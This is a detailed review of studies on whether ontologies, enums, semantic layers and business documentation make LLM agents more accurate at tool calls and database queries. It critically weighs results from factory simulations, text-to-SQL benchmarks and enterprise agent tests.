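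In *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024) propose a loop based on this kind of check. A program translates the model's answer into logic and adds it to the ontology, and a reasoner tests whether the combination is consistent. If it is not, the program finds a minimal set of statements that conflict, translates them back into English, and sends them to the model as an objection.

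The proposal is a roadmap and includes no experiment. It needs a detailed ontology, a reasoner, and reliable translation between natural language and logic. Translating the answer into logic may be the hardest part, because a mistake would make the reasoner test something the model did not write. An agent that writes RDF avoids most of this difficulty because its output is already formal. Monti and colleagues also worried that models would not understand a logical objection, especially one containing a negation, but they were writing about the models of 2024.

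*Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar loop using a reasoner called HermiT. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026) uses HermiT to check the ontology itself for mistakes such as making "restaurant" a subclass of "city".

Reasoning can take much more computation than looking up a term in a list, because the program has to work out what the ontology's rules imply together. Oudshoorn and colleagues studied SHACL validation that also uses an ontology's inferences. In their example, the data record that Linda has a pet bird, and a shape requires pet owners to have a pet. Plain SHACL rejects Linda, but a validator that also uses the ontology's rule that pet birds are pets accepts her. They prove that, in the worst case, the time for this combined validation can grow exponentially with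 the size of the ontology and shapes, even for very simple ontologies, but it grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

A reasoner does not replace the vocabulary check, because an undeclared term such as `priceBracket` usually causes no contradiction for the reasoner to detect. The vocabulary check takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it first and use the reasoner only on data that passes.

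## How much did ontology-derived parameters help in a factory test?

Chethan asked an agent 72 questions about simulated plants, once with free-text parameters and once with enums taken from an ontology. The agent invented an identifier in 31 of the 72 free-text calls and in none of the enum calls, and the number of correct results rose from 14 to 72 with the enums. This is good evidence that an agent needs to see the valid identifiers, but much weaker evidence for ontologies, because a plain list of the identifiers might have worked as well.

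### The experiment

The simulation ran for 30 days in each of six industries, five in manufacturing and one in warehousing. The agent, Qwen3-32B, had twelve tools for analysing production, quality, materials, engineering changes and operations. Chethan wrote one everyday question per tool for each industry and ran each question once per condition, with no retries. The temperature was 0, so the model always picked its most probable next token.

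A companion paper, *Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026), gives the twelve aerospace questions and the parameters each one called for. Four of them show the range:

| Question | Correct parameters |
|---|---|
| "What is the weekly FPY trend at the bonding station?" | Station S4, grouped by week |
| "Alcoa supplier quality over the last 30 days" | Supplier SUP-AL-ALCOA-01 |
| "Current production status for 787 program parts" | Program 787 |
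| "How fast are change packages closing?" | The last 30 days |

FPY is first-pass yield, the share of parts that pass inspection the first time. Seven of the twelve questions required a code, such as S4, that the question did not contain. Two contained the code, so the model only had to copy it, and three needed no identifier.

In the free-text condition, the model saw each parameter's name, type and description but no valid codes, and none of the twelve tools looked up a code by name. In the other condition, each identifier parameter was an enum with context from the ontology.

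### What the model invented

| Industry | Calls with an invented identifier | Typical inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 5 of 12 (42%) | BOND-1, CNC-BAY-A |
| Pharmaceuticals | 6 of 12 (50%) | TABLET-PRESS-1, COATING-LINE |
| Automotive | 5 of 12 (42%) | CASTING-1, HEAT-TREAT-A |
| Electronics | 5 of 12 (42%) | SMT-LINE-1, REFLOW-OVEN |
| Food and beverage | 6 of 12 (50%) | FILLER-1, BOTTLING-LINE |
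| Warehousing | 4 of 12 (33%) | PICK-ZONE-A, SORTER-1 |

The rate varied by type of tool, from 25% for engineering changes (3 of 12) to 50% for quality (9 of 18) and materials (6 of 12). It was 44% for production and 42% for operations. Chethan suggests that quality and materials did worst because failure codes and supplier codes are more specialised. The groups are too small to show whether this is right. For example, the 95% interval for warehousing runs from 12% to 62%.

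Chethan also sorted the 31 invented identifiers by form. Eighteen were readable names for the right thing, such as Bonding-Station for S4. Nine were generic factory labels like Line-1, and four resembled the plant's own codes. For example, the model wrote SUP-TORAY-02 for a supplier whose code was SUP-CF-TORAY-01. In most cases, then, the model had identified the right thing and lacked only its code.

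### The 27 empty results

The free-text results are not fully consistent. The results table lists 31 invented identifiers, 27 empty results and 14 correct results, 72 in total. It labels the empty results "valid query", meaning that the identifier was real but the database had no matching rows. But Chethan writes that 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results and the other four produced database errors. If so, the invented identifiers and correct results account for only 45 of the 72 calls, and the other 27 have no reported outcome.

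The companion paper contains the same contradiction. It defines an empty result as one with no invented parameter, but then attributes all 27 empty results to invented parameters.

A third possibility is that the 27 were also inventions, in addition to the 31, which would bring the total to 58 of 72, or 81%. The same 72 questions returned no empty results with the enums, so the data existed, which suggests this reading is right. The production calls also support it. The aerospace questions for the production tools all name a station in words, and Chethan adapted the same patterns for the other industries, so all 18 production calls should have needed a station code. The model invented 8 codes in those calls and supplied the right identifier in only three calls in the whole experiment, so at least seven production calls must have gone wrong in some other way, and neither paper explains how.

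The breakdowns by industry and by tool both add up to 31, so 43% is the figure to quote. The true rate could be much higher. The individual calls would show whether it is, but Chethan provides them only on request.

### How often did the model know a code?

The 14 correct results with free text overstate how well the model supplied identifiers. Chethan reports that 11 of them came from tools with no identifier parameter, so the model had no identifier to invent. Excluding those calls raises the rate of invention from 43% to at least 51% (31 of 61).

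In the remaining three, the model reused an identifier from another industry that happened to be valid. It could do this because Chethan ran all six industries in one conversation without clearing the history, and codes such as S1 exist in every plant. Chethan argues that clearing the history would have removed these three successes without changing the count of inventions. That seems doubtful, because the model would still have had to write something in those calls and might well have invented a code.

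### Why the zero was certain

In the enum condition, Chethan ran the agent on a Siemens platform that checks every call against the enum before passing it to the tool. The number of invented identifiers reaching the tool would therefore be zero for any model, however often it generated a made-up code.

The guarantee is only that an identifier is on the list, and the list can be wrong. During development, Chethan switched the software from the aerospace plant to the pharmaceutical one, but a cached copy of the tool descriptions kept the aerospace failure codes. The check then rejected three valid pharmaceutical codes.

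The 72 correct results are more informative than the zero, because the model could still have picked the wrong code from the list. Neither paper defines exactly what counted as correct, though, and Chethan judged the answers without an outside panel. The choice was also easy, because the plants had only six to 14 stations and the questions described them in ordinary terms. The result may not carry over to a factory with hundreds of machines, several of which do the same job.

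### Was it the ontology or the list?

In the enum condition, Chethan supplied both the list of codes and the ontology's context for each code, and compared this with supplying neither. Chethan acknowledges that ordinary enums would probably have removed most of the errors.

Li and colleagues tested enums without an ontology on live commercial services. The description of one parameter, a person's department, gave only one of about 18 accepted terms, "executive". Twelve models from eight families sent a term the service did not recognise in all 88 attempts. When the researchers put the accepted terms into an enum and changed nothing else, failures fell to 0 of 89. Unlike Chethan's zero, this result was not guaranteed, since 3 of 395 calls across all the parameters in that part of the study still contained a value outside the enum. A check on the finished call therefore remains useful.

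Some tools may not even need an enum. For two other parameters, the description already listed the accepted terms in a sentence, and the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. Those terms were mostly readable words, so the result does not show that a bare list of S1 to S6 would help. A sentence giving each code with its label might have prevented most of the inventions in the simulated plants, but Chethan did not test this. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service carried their calls.

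An ontology's relations may help a model more in interpreting a tool's results than in making the call. *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (2026) compared a scientific analysis system with and without its ontology. The ontology did not measurably change which tools the model chose, apparently because the tools' own descriptions were enough. It greatly improved how the model interpreted the results, especially when the software retrieved only the relevant entry instead of the whole ontology. Choosing a tool is a different task from filling in a station code, so this does not settle what helped in the factory test. But it fits Chethan's view that the list helps the agent fetch the right data and the relations help it interpret that data.

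### Alternatives the experiment left out

The experiment allowed no retries, so it did not measure how much returning the valid set helps, or whether an agent using free text would have recovered by itself. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that such an agent seldom would. In 94 of their runs, the service returned no rows because it did not recognise a term. The models tried a different value in 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. One model looking for information security staff tried "information security", "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service listed those staff under "it".

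Chethan names retrieval, worked examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning as practical alternatives to the enums, but did not compare the enums with them. Of the three, retrieval has the best evidence, which comes from medical coding. In another version of their test, Born and colleagues had the models pick out the phrases without giving codes. A program then searched SNOMED CT for the five concepts closest to each phrase, and the model chose one. Nonexistent codes almost disappeared. GPT-5.2 gave none, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one each.

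However, accuracy mostly fell. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score dropped from 61.2% when it wrote codes from memory to 22.6% with retrieval, although a separate measure of overlap with the answer key rose from 9.0% to 14.6%. Born and colleagues did not tune the search, and finding the right concept in a vocabulary as large as SNOMED CT is far harder than picking one of six stations. Even so, the result shows that counting invented identifiers is not enough to judge a method, because a system can stop inventing codes and still give more wrong answers.

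### A plant made to fit its ontology

One file per industry defined both the simulated plant and the enums. If Chethan added a station to the file, the simulator produced data for it and the tools accepted its code. The ontology was therefore complete and correct by design, apart from faults such as the stale cache. Real factories have inherited naming schemes, undocumented settings and unrecorded codes. Chethan notes that someone has to discover the ontology there before software can enforce it, and the test did not include that work.

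The closest test with data from a real site concerns a data centre's eleven chillers. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) used 139 maintenance questions from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. GPT-4 answered 65% correctly when it used tools that searched documents and files, and 82% when it wrote queries for a knowledge graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru mention invented equipment identifiers among the failures of the document-based version but do not count them. The graph version also received example queries and one retry after a failed query, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from preventing invented identifiers.

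### How precise is 43%?

If the 72 questions were a random sample, the 95% interval for 31 inventions would run from about 32% to 55%. For the enum condition, we can ask what rate *r* of invention would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in 72 calls:

(1 − *r*)^72 = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 4%

Chethan uses a slightly different method and gets an upper bound of 5%. Both bounds mean little here because the platform's check prevented inventions regardless of what the model did.

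The interval for the free-text condition is probably too narrow because the 72 questions are not independent. They are twelve patterns reworded for six industries, and because they share a conversation, an identifier in one answer could influence the next call. Chethan also wrote the questions to represent what a manufacturing engineer would ask, rather than taking them from real use. Running each question again at temperature 0 would not help, because the same input should give the same output. Rewording the questions would be more useful, for instance by asking about "the machining center" instead of "the CNC station".

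The interval also doesn't account for other naming schemes. The same model would probably have guessed more codes correctly in a plant whose real codes looked like BOND-1.

### Would a newer model do better?

No one appears to have published results for the 72 questions on another model. Chethan used Qwen3-32B because it was the main model available on the platform, and planned to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B next. All three date from 2024, so even that follow-up would be weak evidence about current models.

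The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who tested twelve models, including newer ones such as Grok 4.6. Before they added the enum, the failure rate hardly varied with a model's family, size or price, which suggests that a more capable model is no better at guessing a private vocabulary. The 88 failures in 88 attempts do not show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the team deliberately chose parameters with incomplete documentation and worded the tasks to avoid the service's own terms.

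For a parameter that expected standard language codes, which are public, every model wrote "en", "es" or "fr" without being told to, even though the documentation listed no values. But the station codes are private, so a newer model could do better on them mainly by detecting that it lacks the code. Chethan's test allowed only one attempt and provided no lookup tool, so a model that detected this could do little about it.

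## Does an ontology make answers from company databases more accurate?

An ontology can make these answers more accurate, and in the best-known test it raised accuracy from 17% to 54%. But that test dates from 2023, and its authors worked for a company that sells knowledge-graph software. Newer models write much better queries than older ones did, even without an ontology, and later tests suggest that written business definitions and simpler tables bring much of the same benefit. The most complicated company databases remain difficult with or without an ontology.

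### Turning a question into a query

To answer a manager's question from a database, a model usually has to write a whole query rather than fill in a single parameter such as a station code. It has to name the right tables and columns and work out how the tables connect. Researchers call this task text-to-SQL, after the query language that most company databases use.

Suppose a manager at an insurance company asks for a list of claims, with the policy behind each one. This made-up query contains two mistakes:

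```sql
SELECT claim.claim_number, policy.policy_number
FROM claim
JOIN policy
  ON claim.claim_identifier = policy.policy_identifier
```

The column `claim_number` does not exist, because the database calls it `company_claim_number`. This mistake is easy to notice, since the database rejects the query with an error. The join is more dangerous because both of its columns exist, but it pairs claim 12 with policy 12 only because their internal numbers happen to match. Claims and policies are actually linked through a separate table of coverage details. Once someone corrects the column name, the query runs and returns claims with the wrong policies.

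### The data.world benchmark

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database with 13 of the 199 tables in an industry-standard design. GPT-4 either read the table definitions and wrote SQL, or read an OWL ontology and wrote SPARQL, a query language for RDF graphs. Software from data.world, the authors' employer, translated each SPARQL query into SQL using mappings that people had prepared in advance.

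In *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, Allemang and Sequeda (2024) used the same questions and added a step that checked each query against the ontology and had GPT-4 repair it.

| Type of question | Direct SQL | Knowledge graph | Knowledge graph with check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% | 76.7% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% | 75.1% |
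| Simple, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% | 76.3% |
| Calculation, more than four tables | 0% | 38.5% | 60.6% |
| All questions | 16.7% | 54.2% | 72.6% |

The usually cited figures of 16%, 54% and 72% therefore match the papers. For 27 of the 43 questions, GPT-4 gave no correct answer in any run with direct SQL.

When writing SQL, GPT-4 invented columns, filtered on values that were not in the data, and joined tables incorrectly. When it had the ontology in its prompt, Sequeda and colleagues found no invented classes or properties. The errors they did find were that GPT-4 skipped a step in connecting two things or used a relation backwards.

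It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the ontology, because several things changed at once. The model read different names, wrote queries in a different language, and no longer had to work out the SQL joins, which the mappings handled. Sequeda and colleagues concede that one could call the result predictable, since the graph contained all the context the model needed. They did not test the model writing SQL with the same business knowledge provided as text.

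The scoring marked an answer wrong if it gave a claim's internal identifier instead of its claim number. But each table held only a couple of rows, so a faulty query could return the right answer by luck and be marked correct.

### How the query check works

The check relies mainly on the domain and range of each property. The domain is the class of things a property can describe, and the range is the class of things it can point to. In the insurance ontology, `soldByAgent` has the domain `Policy` and the range `Agent`, because a policy is sold by an agent. Suppose a user asks for all the policies that an agent sold:

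1. GPT-4 reads the ontology and the question, and writes a query containing the pattern `?agent :soldByAgent ?policy`, which is backwards.
2. The checker turns the query's patterns into a small graph, with a placeholder for each variable.
3. It compares this graph with the ontology, using eight fixed rules and no language model.
4. It finds a violation and fills in a template, which explains that `soldByAgent` has the domain `Policy`, while its subject in the query is an `Agent`.
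5. GPT-4 receives the faulty query and the explanation, and rewrites the pattern as `?policy :soldByAgent ?agent`. The repair prompt does not repeat the question or the ontology.
6. The checker tests the new query. If three repairs do not produce one that passes, the system answers "unknown" and does not run the query.

Allemang and Sequeda counted how often each rule found a fault:

| Rule | What it rejects | Share of faults |
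|---|---|---|
| Double domain | Two properties of the same thing that have different domains | 37.5% |
| Domain and range | A property that leads to one kind of thing, followed by one that starts from another | 22.8% |
| Two output rules | A result that shows an internal identifier where a person needs a label | 30.3% |
| Domain | A property used on the wrong class of thing | 4.7% |
| Incorrect property | A property that is not in the ontology | 4.3% |
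| Range and double range | A property that points to the wrong class, or two properties that cannot point to the same thing | 0.5% |

Invented properties accounted for only about one in 23 faults. Most of the others involved real terms in impossible combinations, which would have passed a check against a list of valid terms. This is good evidence that an ontology's relations can catch errors that a list misses.

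The check treats two classes as incompatible unless one is a subclass of the other. Under OWL's open-world assumption, an agent could also be a policy unless the ontology ruled it out. The checker also ignores filters and isn't given the user's question, so it can't detect a query that is consistent with the ontology but doesn't answer the question.

With check and repair, 72.6% of the answers were correct, 8% were "unknown" and 19.4% were wrong. Allemang and Sequeda report this as a gain of almost 30 points over a first-attempt accuracy of 42.9%. That baseline looks too low, because GPT-4 had scored 54.2% in 2023 with the same prompt and data. The 42.9% includes only correct queries that passed the check on the first attempt. The checker may have rejected some correct queries, which GPT-4 then rewrote into other correct ones. If so, the true gain was closer to 18 points.

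### An independent test of the check

Orzechowski and colleagues applied the same eight rules to queries that seven newer models wrote for UniProt, the protein database. The rules flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones. The two output rules are probably the cause, because they forbid identifiers, which this test asked for. The other six rules flagged 34.8% of the wrong answers and 22.1% of the correct ones, which is better than chance but still produces many false alarms.

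Orzechowski and colleagues also built their own check from UniProt's published ontology and let the models retry once after each flag. Across 3,383 answers, the retries fixed 28 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. The strongest models had little left to gain, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly without any ontology.

Familiarity probably explains part of that score. UniProt is public, and Sonnet could write 54% of the correct queries without access to it. The researchers also tested models on Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, before and after replacing its names and identifiers with opaque ones. Accuracy fell from 96% to 68% for Sonnet and from 92% to 30% for Qwen3.8, a smaller open model. A company database with cryptic column names is probably closer to the opaque version, but not every private database is this hard. On a private graph of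 nearly a billion triples, Sonnet answered every question correctly and Qwen3.8 answered 98% correctly, again without an ontology.

Sonnet also did badly on UniProt questions written by people rather than by a program, answering only 11.8% correctly. The ontology check was more useful here, flagging 34% of the wrong answers and 12% of the correct ones. On human-written questions about Rhea, the check did no better than flagging answers at random.

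### The same insurance questions in 2026

Many companies now use a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines as a formal mapping between business concepts and the tables of a database. It resembles a small ontology with formulas attached. If a user asks for total losses by policy, the model only has to choose the metric "total loss" and the grouping "policy". Ordinary software then writes the SQL, so the model cannot invent a column or join the wrong tables, though it can still choose the wrong metric.

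In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared this approach with direct SQL on 11 of data.world's questions. They work for dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer. They ran each question 20 times and compared the results with the company's 2023 test.

| Test | GPT-4 (2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | GPT-5.3 Codex (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL, all 11 questions | 32.7% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
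| Semantic layer, all 11 questions | 60.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Direct SQL, the 8 questions the layer covers | 26.9% | 62.5% | 51.2% |
| Semantic layer, the same 8 questions | 83.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct SQL, all 11, with three added tables | – | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, all 11, with three added tables | – | 98.2% | 100% |

The semantic layer's lead across all 11 questions shrank from 28 points in 2023 to 8 in 2026, less than the 9 points each question is worth. But that total includes three questions on which the layer scored zero. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* explains that these need joins the layer cannot express. On the eight questions it covers, its lead fell only from 56 points to 38 with Claude and 49 with GPT-5.3 Codex.

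Better tables improved accuracy more than the semantic layer did. Ganz and Perigaud had a model create three new tables, each combining several of the originals. With these tables, Claude's accuracy when writing SQL directly rose from 64.5% to 90%, and using the semantic layer added another 8 points.

The two methods also fail differently. A question outside the layer produces an error message, whereas a faulty SQL query often returns a plausible number. This difference may matter more than a few points of accuracy when the figure will appear in a company's accounts.

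The 11 questions were easier than data.world's full set of 43. GPT-4 had scored twice as high on them in 2023 as on the full set, so the 64.5% should not be compared with the original 16.7%. The 11 questions are also too few and too easy to separate good methods now. In *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, Muller-Molina (2026) reports 220 correct answers in 220 attempts for a system that profiles a database automatically instead of relying on a hand-built layer. The report appears on Bodo's website and describes Bodo's own system.

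### Does the knowledge have to be in an ontology?

A plain document can also help a great deal. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, asked three models 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a hand-written description of about 4,000 characters. The description explained, for example, which table to use for online sales and how to calculate a profit margin.

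The models answered 45.5% to 50.5% of the questions correctly without the document and 67.7% to 68.7% with it. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in either condition. Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, another seller of semantic layers, but this result doesn't especially favour their product, because the document was only text in the prompt.

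They also summarise two studies from outside the industry. At the drug company Bayer, GPT-4 answered 8.3% of 60 drug-safety questions correctly with the database schema alone, and 78.3% with a document explaining the business context. On BIRD, a widely used academic benchmark, adding a sentence of background to each question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9%. Human experts improved by about as much, from 72.4% to 93.0%, so the schema evidently lacks information that even skilled SQL writers need.

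None of these studies gave a model the same knowledge both as a document and as an ontology, so they cannot show what the formal structure adds. The formal structure's clearest advantage is that software can enforce it, as the query check and the semantic layer do. Companies combine many sources. For example, *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes LinkedIn's internal chatbot, which uses a knowledge graph built from table schemas, documentation, past queries and company jargon.

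### Harder company databases

An insurance database with 13 tables is small compared with the business databases in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2024), which often have more than 1,000 columns. On one version of this benchmark, with 547 questions, early agents using GPT-4o and o1-preview scored 13% and 24%. By May 2026, the top entry had reached 90.3%. The second-place entry, from AT&T and RelationalAI, used a knowledge graph and scored 86.3%, but the leaderboard does not measure how much the graph contributed.

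These scores need some caution. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 62.8% of the 121 questions with published reference queries. One reference query swapped latitude and longitude, so it searched for weather in the wrong place. The organisers have since updated the reference queries. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) reports that many questions have several valid answers, which led to repeated scoring changes. Scores from different years are therefore not fully comparable. Some published systems also score much lower than the leaders. *ProSPy* (2026), for example, reports 60.5% with Claude Opus 4.5.

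The least encouraging results come from *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024; updated 2026), a benchmark built from three private data warehouses. Most of its 9,128 questions are synthetic, but experts checked them, and the systems scored about as badly on the real ones. The best agent answered 11.4% correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10.8% with GPT-5.2. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

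One BEAVER question is about rooms in the "Stata building". The correct query must use the building's key, 32, which is in a different table from the rooms. It must also join the column `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` to `MEET_PLACE`, although the schema doesn't show that they match. A good ontology could supply both the key and the link between the columns.

Chen and colleagues measured how much such facts help by giving the agent the correct ones for each question. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 18.9% when the agent received the right tables, columns and joins, and to 25.9% when it also received the right values, such as 32, and a breakdown of the question into steps. GPT-5.2 did best, at 30.1%. A real ontology would probably help less, because it describes the whole database and the model would still have to find the relevant parts.

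Most answers were still wrong because the queries were hard to write. Without hints, the same agent correctly answered 32% of the simple questions that needed company knowledge, but only 7.2% of the complex questions that needed none. Even when the prompt gave the correct joins, the models did not always use them.

*Beyond the Harness* (2026) tested more realistic help on 300 BEAVER questions. Short written "cards" of context did no better than direct SQL, but combining cards with other context scored highest. According to the paper, the sample was too small for these results to be conclusive.

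## Does putting an ontology in the prompt make enterprise agents more accurate?

Agents answer questions about a company's business more accurately when the prompt contains the relevant definitions, which can come from an ontology. But in the largest test of this method, plain paragraphs from the same source worked about as well. Nothing forces the model's output to follow the prompt, so the method also cannot guarantee valid identifiers.

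### How ontology injection works

Ontology injection means writing parts of an ontology into the prompt as text. Luong Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, describe how this works in FAOS, a platform for company agents that Luong Tuan developed. Each of its ontologies has three parts:

- **Roles:** how people in a particular job make decisions, which figures they watch and what they may approve. A product manager at a software company, for example, watches customer losses and can approve the release of a feature.
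- **Domain:** the industry's terms, its metrics with their normal ranges, and the regulations that apply.
- **Interactions:** who hands work to whom, and who has to approve it.

When a request arrives, the software loads the ontology for the company's industry and applies any changes the company has made. It then selects the parts relevant to the agent's role and the request, and writes them out as text. If the text exceeds a token budget (2,000 by default), the software cuts interactions first and roles last.

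Nothing checks the model's answer against the ontology. Luong Tuan and Sanyal propose, but have not built, a validator that would look for undefined terms, out-of-range metric values, and unknown workflow steps or regulations. Such a validator might reject many good answers, because the rule that every term must be declared caused the most false alarms in Orzechowski and colleagues' tests.

### The 1,800-run experiment

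Luong Tuan and Sanyal wrote 50 tasks, ten for each of five regulated industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. The Vietnamese tasks were in English but concerned local rules and terms. Claude Sonnet 4, the main model, attempted every task three times under each of four conditions:

1. The model received no information about the industry.
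2. It received eight plain paragraphs, about 2,000 tokens long, from the documents behind the ontology. The paper calls this retrieval, although the researchers had chosen the paragraphs for each industry in advance.
3. It received the ontology as structured text of 2,800 to 3,200 tokens, which is more than the platform's default budget.
4. It received the same ontology text, and a second model then scored the answer and flagged poor ones without changing them.

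That made 600 runs. The researchers repeated them with Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B, for a total of 1,800. Claude Sonnet 4 also graded all the answers.

Two of the four measures need some explanation. Terminological fidelity is the share of the industry terms in an answer that match the ontology's definitions. Metric accuracy is the share of the figures in an answer that fall within the ontology's ranges:

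*metric accuracy* = figures within the ontology's range / all figures cited

Suppose an ontology gives 90% to 100% as the range for an insurer's combined ratio (claims and expenses as a share of premiums). By this formula, an answer that cites 95% is correct, but one that accurately reports a bad year at 108% is wrong. So the measure shows whether an answer agrees with the ontology, which is not always the same as whether it is true. The other two measures are regulatory compliance, the share of cited regulations that the ontology lists, and role consistency, how well an answer fits the role's priorities and style.

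The table gives Claude's average over all four measures.

| Industry | No added text | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | .66 | .94 | .77 | .85 |
| Insurance | .71 | .78 | .79 | .77 |
| Healthcare | .63 | .92 | .81 | .84 |
| Vietnamese banking | .47 | .77 | .76 | .81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | .45 | .72 | .74 | .75 |
| Average | .58 | .83 | .77 | .80 |

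Compared with no added text, the ontology significantly improved metric accuracy and role consistency on all three models. Claude's metric accuracy doubled from .37 to .74. Terminological fidelity did not improve significantly on any model.

The last two columns also show how much chance affects the scores. The quality judge did not change the answers, so the two conditions tested the same prompt, yet the averages for financial technology differ by .08.

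### Plain text did about as well

The plain paragraphs scored highest overall, at .83. Claude did at least as well with them as with the ontology on terminology, metrics and regulations. The difference between the two was not statistically significant on any measure, so the experiment doesn't show that plain text is better. But it gives little reason to build an ontology just to put its text in a prompt.

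Gemma scored significantly higher on role consistency with the ontology than with plain text, the only such result among twelve combinations of model and measure. Luong Tuan and Sanyal suggest that structure helps more with relations between things than with recalling terms. This is possible, but one result in twelve is weak support for it.

Their plain text was also unusually good because someone had already selected and organised it. A company's documents may be long, outdated or contradictory, and Luong Tuan and Sanyal expect the ontology to have a larger advantage over ordinary documents like these. If so, part of the ontology's value may come from collecting and agreeing on the definitions, which a company could also publish in a good handbook.

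Individual tasks show that the two kinds of text did not have the same effects:

| Task | Measure | No added text | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to underwrite a policy | Metric accuracy | .07 | .00 | .69 | .69 |
| Hospital readmissions and infections | Metric accuracy | .42 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vietnamese loan approval | Terminological fidelity | .30 | .90 | .90 | .90 |
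| PCI-DSS levels | Regulatory compliance | 1.00 | 1.00 | .42 | .89 |
| Combined ratio | Terminological fidelity | .81 | .93 | .50 | .51 |
| Policies kept and lapsed | Terminological fidelity | .87 | 1.00 | .57 | .56 |

The plain paragraphs did not help on the underwriting task, so the ontology probably contained the underwriting figure and the paragraphs did not. In that case, the two prompts differed in content as well as in format and length.

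The ontology lowered scores in the last three tasks. The largest drop was on PCI-DSS, a security standard for card payments, where the score fell from 1.00 to .42. This result is also the least reliable, because the same prompt scored .89 in the runs with the quality judge. The two insurance results are more convincing because they barely changed between the last two columns.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the injected text displaced what the model already knew, but the ontology's wording, layout or extra length is a more likely cause. The plain text was also in the prompt, and it raised both insurance scores.

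### How far to trust the scores

Luong Tuan and Sanyal derived the correct answers from the same ontologies they put in the prompts. A model could therefore gain points by repeating its prompt and lose them for an accurate answer that used other terms. This scoring is reasonable for testing whether agents follow a company's own definitions, but higher scores are poor evidence that their answers are more accurate in general. The plain text came from the same source and had the same advantage, so comparing it with the ontology is fairer than comparing either one with no text.

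The use of a model as judge is a smaller concern. Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own answers, but it did so in every condition, and its grades for Qwen and Gemma showed the same pattern. No human experts checked the grades. Luong Tuan and Sanyal cite a study in which experts and model judges agreed on only 64% to 68% of specialist tasks. They estimate that 35% disagreement would shrink the gain in metric accuracy from .37 to about .24.

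The experiment also did not measure invalid identifiers. The tasks required explanations and analysis, so no agent had to fill in a station code or customer number. The results therefore cannot be compared with Chethan's 43%.

### Does grounding help most where the model knows least?

Luong Tuan and Sanyal argue that an ontology helps more where a model has less parametric knowledge, meaning knowledge learned in training. They call this the inverse parametric knowledge effect. The ontology raised Claude's scores by an average of .29 in the two Vietnamese industries and .12 in the other three, and the gap appeared with all three models. Luong Tuan and Sanyal think Vietnamese banking circulars and a company's internal targets are rare in training data, while terms like "combined ratio" are common.

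The claim is plausible, since a text cannot teach a model what it already knows. But the effect looks much smaller with plain text, which raised the Vietnamese scores by about .29 and the others by .21. Plain text helped nearly as much in financial technology and healthcare as in Vietnamese banking. Much of the twofold difference therefore comes from how little the ontology helped in the other industries.

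Low starting scores also leave more room for improvement, and Luong Tuan and Sanyal did not separately measure what the models knew. A better test would first ask the model about each concept several times without the ontology, then use new questions to check whether adding the ontology improved accuracy most on the concepts the model did not know.

A test of seven models on UniProt queries by Orzechowski and colleagues provides some support. They also put one of two ontologies in the prompt, either UniProt's published ontology or a summary that a program had derived from the data, showing which classes and properties occur together. Both fitted within the same token limit.

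| Model | No ontology | Published ontology | Ontology derived from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.7% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

Putting an ontology in the prompt barely improved the strongest models' accuracy but roughly tripled Gemma's. The knowledge it supplies may not fully explain this difference, because weaker models can also struggle to explore a database within a limited number of steps. Without an ontology, Qwen3-Coder gave only 44 checkable answers in 630 attempts.

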